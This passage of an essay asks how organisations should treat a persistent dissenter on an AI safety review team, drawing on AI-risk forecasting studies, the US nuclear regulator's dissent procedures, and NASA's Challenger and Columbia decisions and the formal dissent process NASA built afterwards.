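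The groups' deeper disagreements extended beyond AI. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned group gave more weight to how often the arrival of humans had wiped out less intelligent species. Yet both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform people at most economically valuable mental tasks by 2100. They also estimated the probability of a wider range of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, and the median was 30% among the sceptics and 40% in the concerned group.

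They may also have disagreed less about what to do. One sceptic compared a 1% and a 25% chance of AI killing most of humanity and wrote that "both forecasts easily cross the threshold of being 'too damn high'". A team whose members feel the same way could agree on safeguards without agreeing on the probability.

The project can't show how often experts change their minds, because it had only 22 participants and the institute chose them for how strongly they disagreed. Open Philanthropy funded the project, and its staff also recommended many of the concerned participants. But scientists in other fields report changing their minds more. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, researchers reported a change of belief on one side or the other in about 34% of their answers, reported none in 24%, and said it was complicated in 41%. They rarely gave up their original theory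 but often came away with a more nuanced understanding of the problem.

The record so far also does not show which side to trust. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts from the 2022 tournament on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and both had underestimated progress in AI. This supports treating them as peers on short-term questions but provides little evidence about who is right about 2100.

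### Whether sceptics just haven't heard the arguments

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, gives a more optimistic explanation for disagreement. He surveyed 111 people with experience in AI, about two-thirds of them academics, and found two loose groups. One saw AI as a controllable tool, and the other as a future agent that people might not be able to control. Safety researchers gave the statement that people overstate catastrophic risks an average of 1.6 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.3 for academics and 3.6 for people in industry.

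Many respondents didn't know basic ideas from AI safety. For example, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Respondents who knew more about it were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated. Field suggests that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research rather than from rejecting it.

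The adversarial collaboration counts against this. Its sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the subject, questioned experts from places such as DeepMind, and hardly changed their views. The survey's evidence is also weak. The correlation was only −0.23, and people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it. Field randomly assigned respondents one of four short articles, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news story, and found no clear difference in how their opinions changed.

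Only about 10% of the people he emailed replied, and the sample included about ten safety researchers, most of them from one fellowship programme. Even so, both studies can be partly right. Ignorance may explain why a random machine-learning researcher isn't worried, but not why a well-informed colleague still disagrees after a full discussion. A team should check that the sixth reviewer and the other five know the same material, and should not then assume that more reading will make them agree.

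### What short tasks with known answers can't show

A safety review differs from these experiments in ways that affect how much dissent helps, and perhaps whether it helps or hurts. The students who chose a president had a correct answer to find, and the group already had the facts it needed. Six reviewers may share every fact they have and still not know whether a model has a rare flaw. If it has one, the decisive evidence may not exist until somebody designs a new test.

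Laboratory groups also usually consist of strangers who meet once. They own no shares that would lose value if the group chose the wrong candidate, and they don't have to work with the dissenter the following week. Colleagues have more reason to keep quiet, but they also know whose past warnings turned out to be right, which could make them better than strangers at judging an objection.

These experiments mainly study disagreement at the start of a discussion. Schulz-Hardt's groups benefited because dissent brought out facts that members hadn't yet shared. By the time a disagreement is persistent, the group has already gained much of that benefit. Hidden-profile experiments don't measure how often someone who still disagrees after a full exchange turns out to be right.

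A company could start to measure how reliable its own dissenters are by planting flaws in some models, leaving others alone, and having teams review them without knowing which were which. It would record each reviewer's estimate before and after the discussion and count how often those who still dissented were right. Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, and reviewers who know about the exercise may be unusually suspicious. But even a few dozen reviews would give the company some evidence about its own dissenters, which experiments with students looking at blue slides can't provide.

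## The record of formal dissent programmes at the US nuclear regulator and other agencies

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses and inspects the country's civilian reactors, and it has had written rules for staff who disagree with its positions since 1980. The people who use those rules resemble the sixth reviewer more than laboratory students do, because they are specialists who have usually already argued with their managers without settling the disagreement. The agency has also reviewed its programme many times, so there is some evidence of how it works in practice.

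In March 2026, the agency revised both its non-concurrence procedure, which covers drafts, and its differing professional opinion (DPO) procedure, which covers established positions. Nearly all the evidence concerns the older versions, so they come first here.

### Objecting to a draft

Before a manager signs an important NRC document, several other employees usually have to agree to it. The NRC's *Draft Management Directive 10.158* (2006) set agency-wide rules for those who won't. Under the version that the NRC (2020) later adopted, the process goes roughly like this:

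1. The employee discusses her objection informally. Without a good excuse, she can't skip this step.
2. Once the document is circulating for agreement, she fills in a form with her reasons, the likely effect on the agency's work and what she would do instead.
3. Her supervisor adds comments and can join the objection.
4. A coordinator summarises the issues, and she corrects the summary until they both accept it.
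5. The coordinator evaluates the objection in writing, if she has asked for this, and sends the completed form to everyone whose agreement the document needs. People who have already agreed can change their minds.
6. A senior executive, normally the one above the manager who will sign the document, makes the final decision.

Employees who wrote a document, contributed to it, or had the job of reviewing or agreeing to it can file a dissent about it. Other employees need a manager's permission, and contractors can't use the process.

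An executive decides, rather than an independent panel. This executive supervises the manager who wants to issue the document, and also chooses the coordinator or does that job personally. The fifth step partly makes up for this lack of independence by giving every colleague who has agreed to the document a written reason to reconsider, and one open objection may prompt others, as in Asch's experiments.

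The manager normally can't sign the document until the evaluation is finished. In rare cases he can sign earlier, after coordinating with the director of the office that runs the programme. So one employee can delay a decision but can't block it, and under the directive, nobody should hold her responsible for the delay. If the six reviewers had this rule, the sixth could delay the release long enough to get an answer.

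An employee whose objection fails still has to do any work the decision assigns to her. She can also file a differing professional opinion (DPO) on the same question once the document is issued. If she changes her mind and withdraws the objection, the official document won't show that she objected, although the agency keeps the form she filed.

An employee who doesn't want to go through this process can ask the agency to take her name off the list of people agreeing to the document. Her supervisor has to tell the manager who signs it that she disagreed, but anyone who looks up the document later will see only a shorter list of names and no objection. A safety team that lets its dissenter drop out quietly would create the same problem, because the remaining signatures would look unanimous.

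When a document goes to the commissioners who head the agency, the objection form has to go with it, so they can read the objection in the employee's own words instead of relying on a summary by the people she disagrees with. Executives at an AI company could ask for the same thing with almost no extra work.

### Challenging a position the agency has already adopted

The DPO process is slower and more independent. Under the NRC's 2023 rules, any employee or contractor can challenge an established position, with a few exceptions such as the commissioners. The filer explains what the agency has got wrong, what could happen if it doesn't change its position, and how serious and urgent she thinks the issue is. She can also suggest members for the panel that reviews her case.

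The panel normally has three members. If she provides a list of names, one member comes from it. The chair is a senior manager or adviser, normally from a different office, and can never be her supervisor or her supervisor's supervisor. As far as possible, nobody who helped form the disputed position should serve. The panel agrees a summary of the issues with her, reviews documents, interviews people and makes recommendations.

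Although the review is independent, its recommendations aren't binding. The head of the office or region that produced the disputed document normally makes the decision, and that person may well have approved the position in the first place.

The agency's timetable, in business days, was:

| Stage | Goal |
|---|---|
| Screen the submission | 10 |
| Try to settle it informally | 10 |
| Set up the panel | 10 |
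| Panel investigates and reports | 75 |
| Office head decides | 30 |
| **Total** | **135** |

An employee then has 15 business days to appeal to the agency's executive director for operations, its most senior staff member. If the employee's office reports directly to the commissioners, they hear the appeal instead. Contractors can't appeal. The agency aims to complete an appeal within 77 business days, and the outcome is final. A case that includes an appeal could therefore take about ten and a half months even if everyone meets the deadlines.

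Unlike a non-concurrence, a differing professional opinion (DPO) doesn't automatically delay anything. Managers are expected to act if the filer seems to have found an immediate danger. Otherwise the agency's position stays in force during the review, and the filer has to keep working under it. This makes sense for a regulator with thousands of existing positions, which nobody could rely on if any employee could suspend one. But the agency could spend most of a year following a position that turns out to be wrong. An AI company that used only this route would usually hear the objection after it had released the model.

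The panel isn't supposed to consider the filer's qualifications or motives, which makes it harder to dismiss her as not being a peer. It also means the panel can't give extra weight to someone whose last three warnings were right. That seems a reasonable trade-off when the panel has months to examine the argument itself, but the dissenter's record is more useful to a team that has to decide within days.

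Once a case closes, the filer can ask the agency to publish it, with or without their name. Management decides whether to publish it, and keeps the file for 30 years either way. Employees can also submit a differing professional opinion (DPO) through a manager who keeps their identity confidential. The agency doesn't process anonymous submissions as DPOs, but may refer them to investigators.

Both procedures prohibit retaliation by managers or colleagues, and anyone who retaliates can be disciplined. Filing a DPO may not count against an employee in a performance appraisal. Someone who thinks she has suffered for filing can complain to the agency's inspector general or to the US Office of Special Counsel, which protects federal whistleblowers. The rules also list a union grievance procedure, but that may no longer be available. The NRC (2025) removed references to its union agreement from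 another directive, citing an executive order that excludes some agencies from federal labour-relations programmes.

### An inspector who used both routes

Michael Peck was the NRC's senior resident inspector at Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant on the California coast. In 2008, geologists discovered the Shoreline fault just offshore. The plant's owner, Pacific Gas and Electric, later estimated that this fault and two others nearby could shake the plant harder than one of the earthquakes in its design basis, the set of conditions its licence requires it to withstand. Peck thought the company therefore had to prove that the plant's safety equipment would still meet the licence's requirements, or shut down the reactors.

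In 2012 Peck refused to concur with an inspection report that didn't reach this conclusion, but the agency issued it anyway. He filed a differing professional opinion (DPO) in July 2013, and a review panel disagreed with him. The office director rejected the DPO in 2014. Peck appealed, and the executive director rejected the appeal that September, about 14 months after Peck filed the DPO. The reactors kept running throughout the dispute. The agency then published the case file, by which time the Associated Press had already reported on his objection.

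The agency mainly argued that engineers had already analysed the plant for a bigger earthquake on another fault, the Hosgri, and that shaking from the newly studied faults would fall within that analysis. Peck replied that the Hosgri analysis had used less demanding assumptions and couldn't replace the licence's ordinary earthquake requirements.

So a large part of the dispute was about what a rule required. A major earthquake wouldn't fully settle it, because even if the plant survived, Peck could still have been right about the licence. He did get the review the process promised. Three people who hadn't made the decision examined his argument, two senior officials answered it in writing, and the public could eventually read both sides, but no one outside the agency had a say in who was right.

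### What auditors and filers thought of it

By 2000, three internal reviews had found that employees feared reprisals and thought filing looked bad. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Review of NRC's Differing Professional View/Differing Professional Opinion Program* (2000) concluded that these problems had persisted. At that time the process had an extra step. Employees first filed an informal "differing professional view", which they could turn into a differing professional opinion (DPO) if they didn't like the answer.

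The auditors interviewed 27 employees who had experience of the process. Of the 21 who gave an opinion, 11 thought it was ineffective. Only 9 of the 27 believed that anyone had directly addressed their issues. Even so, 18 said they would use it again, for reasons such as the importance of the issue, and only 3 said they never would.

In a 1998 staff survey, only 31% of employees believed the process worked properly, and 39% said they were satisfied with it.

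Some filers complained of bias, pointing out that managers chose two of the three panel members and that the chair was always a manager. One former employee had argued that the agency was relying on incorrect information, and the panel assigned someone who had worked on the original calculations to check them. He said his supervisor also told him not to be surprised by his performance evaluation, which he took as a threat. He said that the environment became hostile and that he left because of it. The auditors passed his complaint to management without deciding whether it was true.

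Other complaints were about things no rule had prevented managers from doing. One supervisor refused to give an employee time to write up a concern, so the employee never filed it. An office director took seven months after receiving a panel's recommendations to tell the filer his decision, when the guideline was seven days. In another case, a panel ruled against the filer on the technical question but found flaws in the programme he was criticising and recommended improvements. The office director accepted the recommendations, but a division director then ignored them.

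Only one of the seven offices the auditors examined met the deadlines for differing professional views. One employee's differing professional opinion had been open for about nine years. Records were so poor that the auditors couldn't find an accurate list of cases, and they questioned how the agency could evaluate the programme without one.

The agency responded by setting up its own panel, which reported its findings in the NRC's *Differing Professional Views or Opinions* (2002). A deputy director in the agency's investigations office chaired the panel, and the other members were four senior managers and a union representative. They read the files on all 47 cases since the last review in 1994 (39 differing professional views and 8 differing professional opinions), though members stayed out of cases they had been involved in. They also interviewed senior managers and 19 people who had filed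 cases or sat on case panels.

They broadly agreed with the auditors. They wrote that some filers believed the process could damage their careers, and that this belief "taints the organizational climate" whether or not it was accurate. Neither review compared filers' pay or promotions with those of similar colleagues, so nobody could tell from them how common retaliation was. It is still sensible to take the belief seriously, because an employee deciding whether to file doesn't have that information either and will go by what she has heard.

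The 2002 panel recommended dropping the extra step, appointing one person to run the programme, and closing cases within 120 calendar days. By 2004 the rules included a programme manager (NRC 2004), and the current process no longer has the extra step. But the later goal for closing cases is 135 business days, which is more than six months and longer than the panel recommended.

Outside critics doubted that any of this had changed the culture. David Lochbaum, a nuclear engineer at the Union of Concerned Scientists, which has campaigned for stricter nuclear regulation, argued in *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* (2017) that the NRC did not meet the standard it sets for plant owners. It expects them to make sure workers can raise safety concerns without fear.

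The agency looked at both procedures again the next year. Harrison (2018), in *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, collected more than 400 concerns from earlier reviews, interviews and written comments, and sorted them into 24 categories, such as independence, trust and the quality of reviews. He then checked them against the agency's tracking data, which confirmed the concerns about slowness but couldn't confirm or refute any of the others, because the tracking systems didn't cover them.

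That may help explain why reforms have concentrated on time, since a manager can look up that a case took 200 days but not whether the panel was fair. Harrison worked for the office that ran both procedures, which is another reason to want outside evidence, though he interviewed critics as well as nuclear companies.

### How often the dissenters were right

One rough guide is the 2002 panel's search for filers to reward for a significant contribution to the agency or to public safety. The panel picked out 16 promising cases from 47, then ruled out 3 as not significant enough. Six of the remaining 13 filers had already received enough recognition. The panel proposed awards for two others, whose objections had led to "changed and improved regulatory decisions", and letters of commendation for the last five.

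A group made up mostly of managers judged about 13 of the 47 cases, or 28%, to be valuable. That is a good result from roughly six cases a year, so an organisation would be foolish to treat persistent dissenters as a nuisance, even if most of them don't change anything.

But the 28% isn't the probability that a dissenter is right, because the panel considered how much each case had affected the agency's operations. A correct warning that managers rejected would have had little effect, so its filer could have got no credit. A filer can also lose the argument and still draw attention to a flaw, as the employee with the ignored recommendations did.

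The share of dissents the agency accepted wouldn't show how often dissenters were right. An agency that never admits mistakes would reject every dissent, and one that gives in to avoid trouble would accept every dissent, whether or not the dissenters were right. Severe nuclear accidents are also too rare to show who was right. If a dissenter says that a type of failure has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year and the agency says 1 in 100,000, ten years without such a failure would be almost equally likely under either estimate.

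The cases that reach a formal process are also unusual. If an employee points out an error and her supervisor fixes it that afternoon, no one files anything. Harrison notes that the agency makes thousands of regulatory decisions a year and has no way to count the disagreements settled informally. The record may therefore omit cases where the dissenter was easily shown to be right, which would make dissenters seem right less often than they are. It also leaves out people who were too frightened to file, and nobody knows how often they would have been right.

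For the same reason, the number of cases is a poor measure of success. Harrison's interviewees largely agreed that it can rise or fall for good or bad reasons. Staff might file ten non-concurrences because they trust the process, or because their supervisors have stopped listening.

The interviewees also agreed that the NRC should keep both procedures even if they never changed a decision, because the agency values giving staff a formal way to express their views and get a response. That is a respectable reason, but a safety team needs others too. If the sixth reviewer's objections never change a release, a test or a safeguard, she will probably stop making them. Harrison likewise says that a good objection improves a decision only if the employee raises it and the process then reaches the right answer. He adds that a bad experience can discourage the employee, and anyone who hears about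 it, from raising objections.

### Channels that deliver a message and channels that settle a question

The NRC commissioned a survey of about 20 federal agencies for its 2002 report and found that their programmes were less formal than its own. One agency had a hotline, and another expected ordinary discussion to produce agreement before it took a position. The Department of Energy had copied the NRC's process.

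The State Department's Dissent Channel, which dates from 1971, is the best-known programme that mainly passes on dissenting views. A diplomat who disagrees with US foreign policy can write to the Secretary of State's policy planning staff, who are expected to send a substantive reply, usually within two months. No panel of independent colleagues reviews the dissent, nobody has to decide formally whether the diplomat is right, and there is no appeal. In 2016, 51 officials used the channel to call for military strikes against the Syrian government, but the policy did not change.

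That is a reasonable design for foreign policy, where an elected president is entitled to reject advice for political reasons, but it would be a poor way to handle the sixth reviewer's 30%. Her claim is about a fact that tests might help to establish, so she needs someone to investigate it rather than a reply from the chief executive's office.

The NRC's process requires somebody to examine the question and give reasons for the answer. A company can adopt parts of this process without copying all of it. Harrison compares the NRC with four organisations, using a consultant's study from 2013 and newer information from NASA, whose procedure is called Formal Dissent. At the drug-review centre of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a decision-maker who went against a recommendation had to write a memo explaining why. NASA, the FDA and the drug company Pfizer all had an ombudsman, a neutral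 person who helps to resolve complaints, and Harrison recommended that the NRC appoint one. He also recommended making outcomes more visible to staff, as the FDA had done. The FDA's survey results improved afterwards, although a survey can't show that its decisions got better.

Staff in the air-traffic branch of the Federal Aviation Administration could formally refuse to concur only with management directives, and only because of serious operational or legal concerns or major flaws in the process. Senior managers at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected such limits. They wanted to keep entry to their own programme unrestricted and spend less effort on minor issues after staff had submitted them.

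I think they were right, although the argument depends on how many people file objections. Turning away a good objection might do far more harm than spending some time on a bad one, and nobody can reliably tell them apart without reviewing them. With only a handful of objections a year, reviewing them all takes little time.

None of the three government programmes in the comparison measured its performance except through staff surveys, so the NRC couldn't learn from them how often formal dissent catches a real mistake.

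### The 2026 revision

In March 2026 the NRC made both procedures much faster. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) gives these figures, in business days:

| | Before | New target |
|---|---|---|
| Non-concurrence | 59 (typical time taken) | 11 to 15 |
| DPO | 135 (goal, not always met) | 11 to 21 |

Employees use the two procedures at most about ten times a year. Mike King, the agency's executive director for operations, argued that these cases had often caused long delays over issues that were "not all that safety significant". A new screening tool ranks each case by its importance for safety, and more important cases get more resources. Staff also check whether the agency has already dealt with the issue. The people who handle a case now work on nothing else until they finish, whereas they used to fit it around their normal jobs. King said reviews would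 be as thorough as before.

Congress had asked for part of this in the ADVANCE Act of 2024, a law meant to speed up the licensing of new reactors. The act directed the agency to make sure that a differing opinion affects decisions and schedules only in proportion to its safety significance. The agency was also responding to Executive Order 14300, in which President Trump ordered it to become more efficient and to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months.

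In 2018, Harrison's interviewees already supported scaling the response to the size of the issue, and the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) recommended that the agency continue doing so. The Alliance is a think tank that promotes advanced reactors, so it has an interest in quick approvals, but the principle is sound. A dispute about an office procedure shouldn't take as long to resolve as one about whether a reactor can survive an earthquake.

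A faster answer can also help the dissenter. If she is right, the agency corrects its mistake months earlier. This matters most for a DPO, because the disputed position stays in force during the review. Delays to licensing are mainly a problem with non-concurrences, which hold up the document, so King's argument about delays is a much better reason to speed up non-concurrences than DPOs.

The new target for DPOs is also the harder one to believe. Under the old timetable, a panel had 75 business days just to investigate. The agency now wants to finish the whole case within 21, about as long as it used to allow for screening and informal talks. Having people work on a case full-time will save a lot of time if cases used to sit on their desks for weeks, but less if they have to wait for an outside expert or a new calculation.

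So far the agency has evidence from two trials, both non-concurrences, which took an average of 7.5 business days. They show that the agency can finish quickly, but two cases are too few to show that it usually will, and the times don't show whether the answers were good.

The screening tool has a more basic problem, since people often disagree about safety significance itself. If the sixth reviewer filed an objection under a similar system, and the screener shared the majority's view that there's a 1% chance of a flaw, the objection might look minor and get a quick review that is unlikely to find anything. The screen would be much safer if it ranked objections by how bad the consequences would be if the dissenter were right. Under the 2023 rules, the filer rated the issue's safety significance, and a company that adopts a screen should at least ask dissenters to do the same.

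In a dispute from the same month, for example, an NRC employee filed a non-concurrence about the criteria for deciding which problems are more than minor. The criteria were part of changes that NRC staff had proposed to how the agency inspects reactors. The staff wrote in their paper to the commissioners that they had considered the employee's view, and on 25 March the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026) announced that the commissioners had approved the changes, including the criteria. The objection reached the commissioners but didn't prevent the decision. An objection about how to decide what counts as minor is also difficult to judge fairly with any screen of this kind.

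The NRC could test the new system on its old cases. It keeps DPO files for 30 years, so it could remove the outcomes from some of them and give them to staff who don't know how the cases ended. If the screen gave a low rank to objections that had changed the agency's position, the agency would know it was saving time on the wrong cases.

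## Case histories from spaceflight and drug approval

Accident inquiries are better able to show whether a dissenter was right than the nuclear regulator's files, which seldom do. Investigators examine the wreckage as well as the memos and question people on both sides. The best-documented arguments between engineers and managers come from NASA, where two of them each ended in the loss of a space shuttle and its crew.

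### Challenger and the cold O-rings

The shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing seven people. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident concluded that a joint in the right-hand booster rocket had failed. Rubber seals called O-rings should have kept hot gas from escaping through the joint.

The evening before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's boosters, advised NASA by telephone not to launch. Both sides knew the booster joint well. Roger Boisjoly had inspected O-rings from earlier flights, and Arnold Thompson supervised structures at Thiokol. At NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, Lawrence Mulloy managed the booster project and George Hardy was deputy director of science and engineering. An outsider would have had little reason to trust one pair's judgment over the other's.

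The forecast for launch time was 26°F (−3°C). On the earlier flight with the coldest O-rings, they had been at 53°F (12°C), and soot had blown past the first of the joint's two rings. Boisjoly argued that cold rubber would seal more slowly, and compared it to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. But soot had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F. When asked to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. He and Thompson had been trying since October to get data on how well the rubber sprang back.

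Mulloy thought the second ring would hold if the first one leaked. He could also point to two tests at 30°F in which an O-ring had sealed, although not in a real joint. Thiokol wanted a minimum launch temperature of 53°F. Mulloy objected to a new launch rule on the eve of a flight, after 24 successful flights without one, and said that NASA might not be able to launch until April under it. Hardy said he was appalled by Thiokol's recommendation but wouldn't launch against it.

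Thiokol had something close to a veto, and its managers gave it up. The Thiokol group left the call for about half an hour to talk among themselves. Boisjoly and Thompson argued against launching until they saw that nobody was listening. According to Boisjoly, no engineer in the room spoke in favour of launching. A senior vice president, Jerry Mason, then asked Bob Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his position, and Thiokol recommended a launch.

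Lund later told the Presidential Commission that Thiokol normally had to prove to Marshall that its boosters were ready to fly. That evening, he and his colleagues found themselves trying to prove that the boosters would fail, and they couldn't. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, pointed out that demanding such proof was unreasonable. Even on the flight that killed the crew, five of Challenger's six joints of this type held, so a proof that cold makes the joint fail would have been wrong about those five.

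The engineers only needed to show that the risk was too high for a launch that could wait for warmer weather. By the threshold described earlier, even a small chance of losing a shuttle would have justified a delay. The managers on that call made the mistake of asking for proof that a flaw existed, and a team repeats it when it asks the same of its dissenter.

### The flights missing from the comparison

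The engineers' case was stronger than they managed to show. When the two sides discussed temperature, they compared flights with O-ring damage. Among those flights, temperature didn't seem to matter much, since there was damage at both 53°F and 75°F. But to know how often damage happened at each temperature, they also had to count the flights without any.

The Commission later compared O-ring damage across launch temperatures. All four flights below 65°F had damage, compared with three of about 20 warmer flights. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is about 1 in 300. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because choosing the 65°F dividing line after seeing the data makes the pattern look stronger than it is. The data also couldn't show how an O-ring would behave almost 30 degrees colder than on any previous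 flight. Still, the data supported Boisjoly, and NASA and Thiokol already had them.

Safety reviewers could easily repeat this error. If they collect only the transcripts in which a model misbehaved, they may find that it misbehaved in both long and short conversations and decide that length doesn't matter. They would also need to count the conversations in which nothing went wrong.

### What senior managers didn't hear

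When the call resumed, a NASA manager, Stanley Reinartz, asked whether anyone disagreed with the new recommendation, and nobody answered. Boisjoly believed he had done all he could and that managers had the right to decide. His colleague Allan McDonald had kept arguing with NASA staff at the launch site during the break, but staff at the other NASA centre couldn't hear him.

Shortly afterwards, Mulloy telephoned Arnold Aldrich, who managed the whole shuttle programme, and warned him that NASA might lose some of the boosters' parachutes in rough seas. He didn't mention the O-rings, because he thought people at his own level had settled the matter. At five the next morning, he and Reinartz told Marshall's director much the same thing. The Commission thought it highly unlikely that the top decision-makers would have launched if they had known all the facts.

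An executive who hears only that "the team discussed it and agreed" is in the same position as Marshall's director, who testified that he would have objected if he had known that almost all of Thiokol's engineers opposed the launch. The company had changed its official answer even though its engineers hadn't changed their minds.

### How damage became normal

The argument had begun years before that call. In its chapter on the history of the joint, the Presidential Commission describes a 1977 test that showed the joint opened under pressure instead of closing. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, called for a redesign. He also wrote two memos that his branch chief signed. In the second, he called Thiokol's position on the design "completely unacceptable". The Commission found no reply to either memo.

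In 1981, hot gas burned an O-ring on the shuttle's second flight. The damage didn't come up at the top-level readiness review for the next flight. As damage recurred, NASA and Thiokol increased the amount they considered acceptable. By July 1985, the problem was serious enough for a formal restriction on launches, but Mulloy waived it for each of the six flights before Challenger. His superiors didn't know about the restriction or the waivers.

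The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), called this process the normalization of deviance. People see something the design doesn't allow for, find an explanation or a fix, and fly again. When the shuttle comes back, they treat the problem as one they understand. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, the repeated fixes seemed to work, so NASA came to see the O-rings as an acceptable risk. Vaughan concluded that the launch was a disastrous mistake rather than misconduct.

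Mulloy's testimony fits her account, since he insisted that the launch broke no rule and needed no waiver. Her theory doesn't explain everything, because Thiokol's engineers worked in the same culture and still saw the danger. But even Boisjoly had treated some damage as a concern rather than a reason to ground the shuttle, and he objected when the cold took conditions outside the range he was used to. Someone who joins a safety team late or has spent time elsewhere may notice a risk that everyone else has slowly got used to.

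### Columbia and the pictures nobody took

On 16 January 2003, 82 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank of the shuttle Columbia and hit the shuttle's left wing. Foam had come off on most earlier flights without causing a disaster. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report* (2003) describes three attempts by engineers and contractors to get pictures of the wing from military satellites or telescopes while Columbia was in orbit.

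Rodney Rocha, a NASA structural engineer, helped lead the team assessing the damage. He and his colleagues said they couldn't tell how bad it was without better pictures, but they weren't claiming that the crew would die. The computer model they had to use was designed for debris hundreds of times smaller than the foam. A respected specialist in the shuttle's heat tiles reassured some managers, but the foam had hit the carbon panels on the front edge of the wing, which weren't his field.

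The military had started to respond when Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, asked her colleagues who needed the pictures. She couldn't find anyone with a formal requirement and had the request cancelled. She didn't ask the engineers on the assessment team. They had sent their request through their own engineering managers rather than the mission's chain of command, so she didn't recognize it as theirs.

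Rocha wrote an email calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible", but didn't send it. The team finished its analysis without pictures, and managers heard that the foam posed no danger to the flight. Columbia broke up during re-entry on 1 February, killing all seven people aboard. In a later test, investigators fired foam at a wing panel and made a hole about 16 inches across.

The Board noticed the same reversal as in 1986, with engineers having to show that the damage was dangerous before they could get the pictures needed to find out. Refusing the pictures was a poor decision even for a manager who thought the engineers were wrong, because taking them would have required few resources compared with a launch delay. The Board thought that a rescue by another shuttle would have been difficult but feasible if NASA had found the damage early enough. The sixth reviewer would face the same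 problem if a colleague refused to run an easy test because she hadn't shown that it would find anything.

### The procedure NASA built afterwards

The Columbia Board recommended an engineering authority that was independent of the shuttle programme and had no responsibility for its cost or schedule. *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent* (Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner, 2023) describes how NASA first gave this role to independent "warrant holders", in a system based on the US Navy's submarine safety programme. Senior engineers within the normal engineering hierarchy now hold the authority. There are separate technical authorities for engineering, safety and crew health.

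In *A Look Under the Hood of NPR 7120.5D*, Blythe explains that NASA's technical authorities are funded separately from the projects they oversee, so a project manager can't cut the budget of someone who says no. The project manager is still ultimately responsible for a safe and successful mission.

NASA also created a formal procedure for disagreement. In NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process* (2007), a set of training slides, a disagreement qualifies only if it passes three tests:

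- It has a sound rationale, not just "unyielding opposition".
- The dissenter judges it important enough for higher management to review and decide.
- The dissenter specifically asks for the formal process.

NASA gives staff three choices: agree, disagree but fully support the decision, or disagree and file a dissent. Someone who would have done things differently, or who prefers the alternative but can live with the decision, doesn't have a dissent. This distinction helps a manager tell a preference from a warning. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQ’s* makes clear that the dissenter decides whether an issue is important enough to file, so a manager can't block a filing by calling it trivial.

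Under the current policy, which NASA (2020) issued and has since amended, and the guidance from 2007, the procedure works like this:

1. The dissenter asks her manager to record the disagreement and resolve it formally.
2. The two sides jointly write down the facts they agree on, followed by their own positions, reasons and recommendations.
3. They present this together to the next level of management. The level above that also hears that a dissent exists.
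4. The manager gives a written decision to the dissenter, and it becomes part of the project's record.
5. If she isn't satisfied, she can appeal one level at a time, as far as the NASA Administrator.

In urgent cases, the two sides can present their views orally. The head of a NASA centre can also ask for a faster hearing at any level.

The joint document is the best part of this design. According to NASA's guidance, writing it makes disputes less personal and sometimes resolves them before anyone senior gets involved. It also prevents one side from summarising the other's view, since a summary of that kind led Marshall's director to believe that everyone agreed. If Thiokol's engineers had been able to use the procedure in 1986, Reinartz would have had to hear both sides, and Aldrich would have learned of the dispute.

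They might not have been able to use it, though. The policy covers contractors only as far as their contracts provide, and Boisjoly worked for a contractor. He might also have struggled to meet the requirement for a sound rationale. Hyde and colleagues tell staff that the process is "data-driven" and that a dissenter must bring a well-supported argument. A strict manager could reject a dissent if the engineer's main point is that the data don't exist. A company that copies these rules should state that missing evidence can be grounds for dissent.

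A NASA dissent also doesn't automatically stop anything, unlike a non-concurrence at the nuclear regulator. The manager should try to resolve the dissent first, but he can "proceed at risk" if he tells the people above him. In extreme cases, the head of safety has a separate power to suspend work.

Hyde and colleagues also warn about "churn", in which people disagree strongly but never file a dissent, or delay a decision by threatening to file one. They say it happens most often when a project has accepted a risk and the argument continues because nobody has forced a resolution. They also count objections that continue after a senior enough manager has ruled. Counting these as churn seems fair when nothing has changed, but a dissenter who finds new evidence needs a way to reopen the question.

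### STS-121 and a safe return

Shuttle flights resumed in July 2005, and the tank again shed a large piece of foam on the first flight. NASA removed the section it came from. For the next flight, STS-121, the remaining worry was a set of foam wedges called ice-frost ramps, which cover brackets on the outside of the tank.

At the readiness review in June 2006, NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, a former shuttle commander, advised against launching until engineers had redesigned the ramps. The Administrator, Michael Griffin, disagreed. He was also an experienced aerospace engineer, so the dispute can't be explained by a manager's ignorance of the technology.

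Griffin decided to fly. He argued that a long delay would squeeze the remaining flights into too little time before the shuttle's retirement in 2010, which would create its own risks. Shuttle managers also wanted to test one big change to the tank at a time. If foam damaged the shuttle, the crew could shelter on the International Space Station until another shuttle fetched them. Griffin accepted that NASA might lose a vehicle, and said he would move to shut down the programme if it did.

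Scolese and O'Connor didn't appeal. In a joint statement, they said they still wanted the ramps redesigned before launch but didn't think the problem threatened the crew's safe return. They also said Griffin, the Administrator, had heard their views and was knowingly accepting the risk. They accepted his right to decide whether to risk an expensive vehicle. They might have acted differently if the crew couldn't have waited for rescue at the space station, although the rescue would also have depended on a tank with the same kind of ramps.

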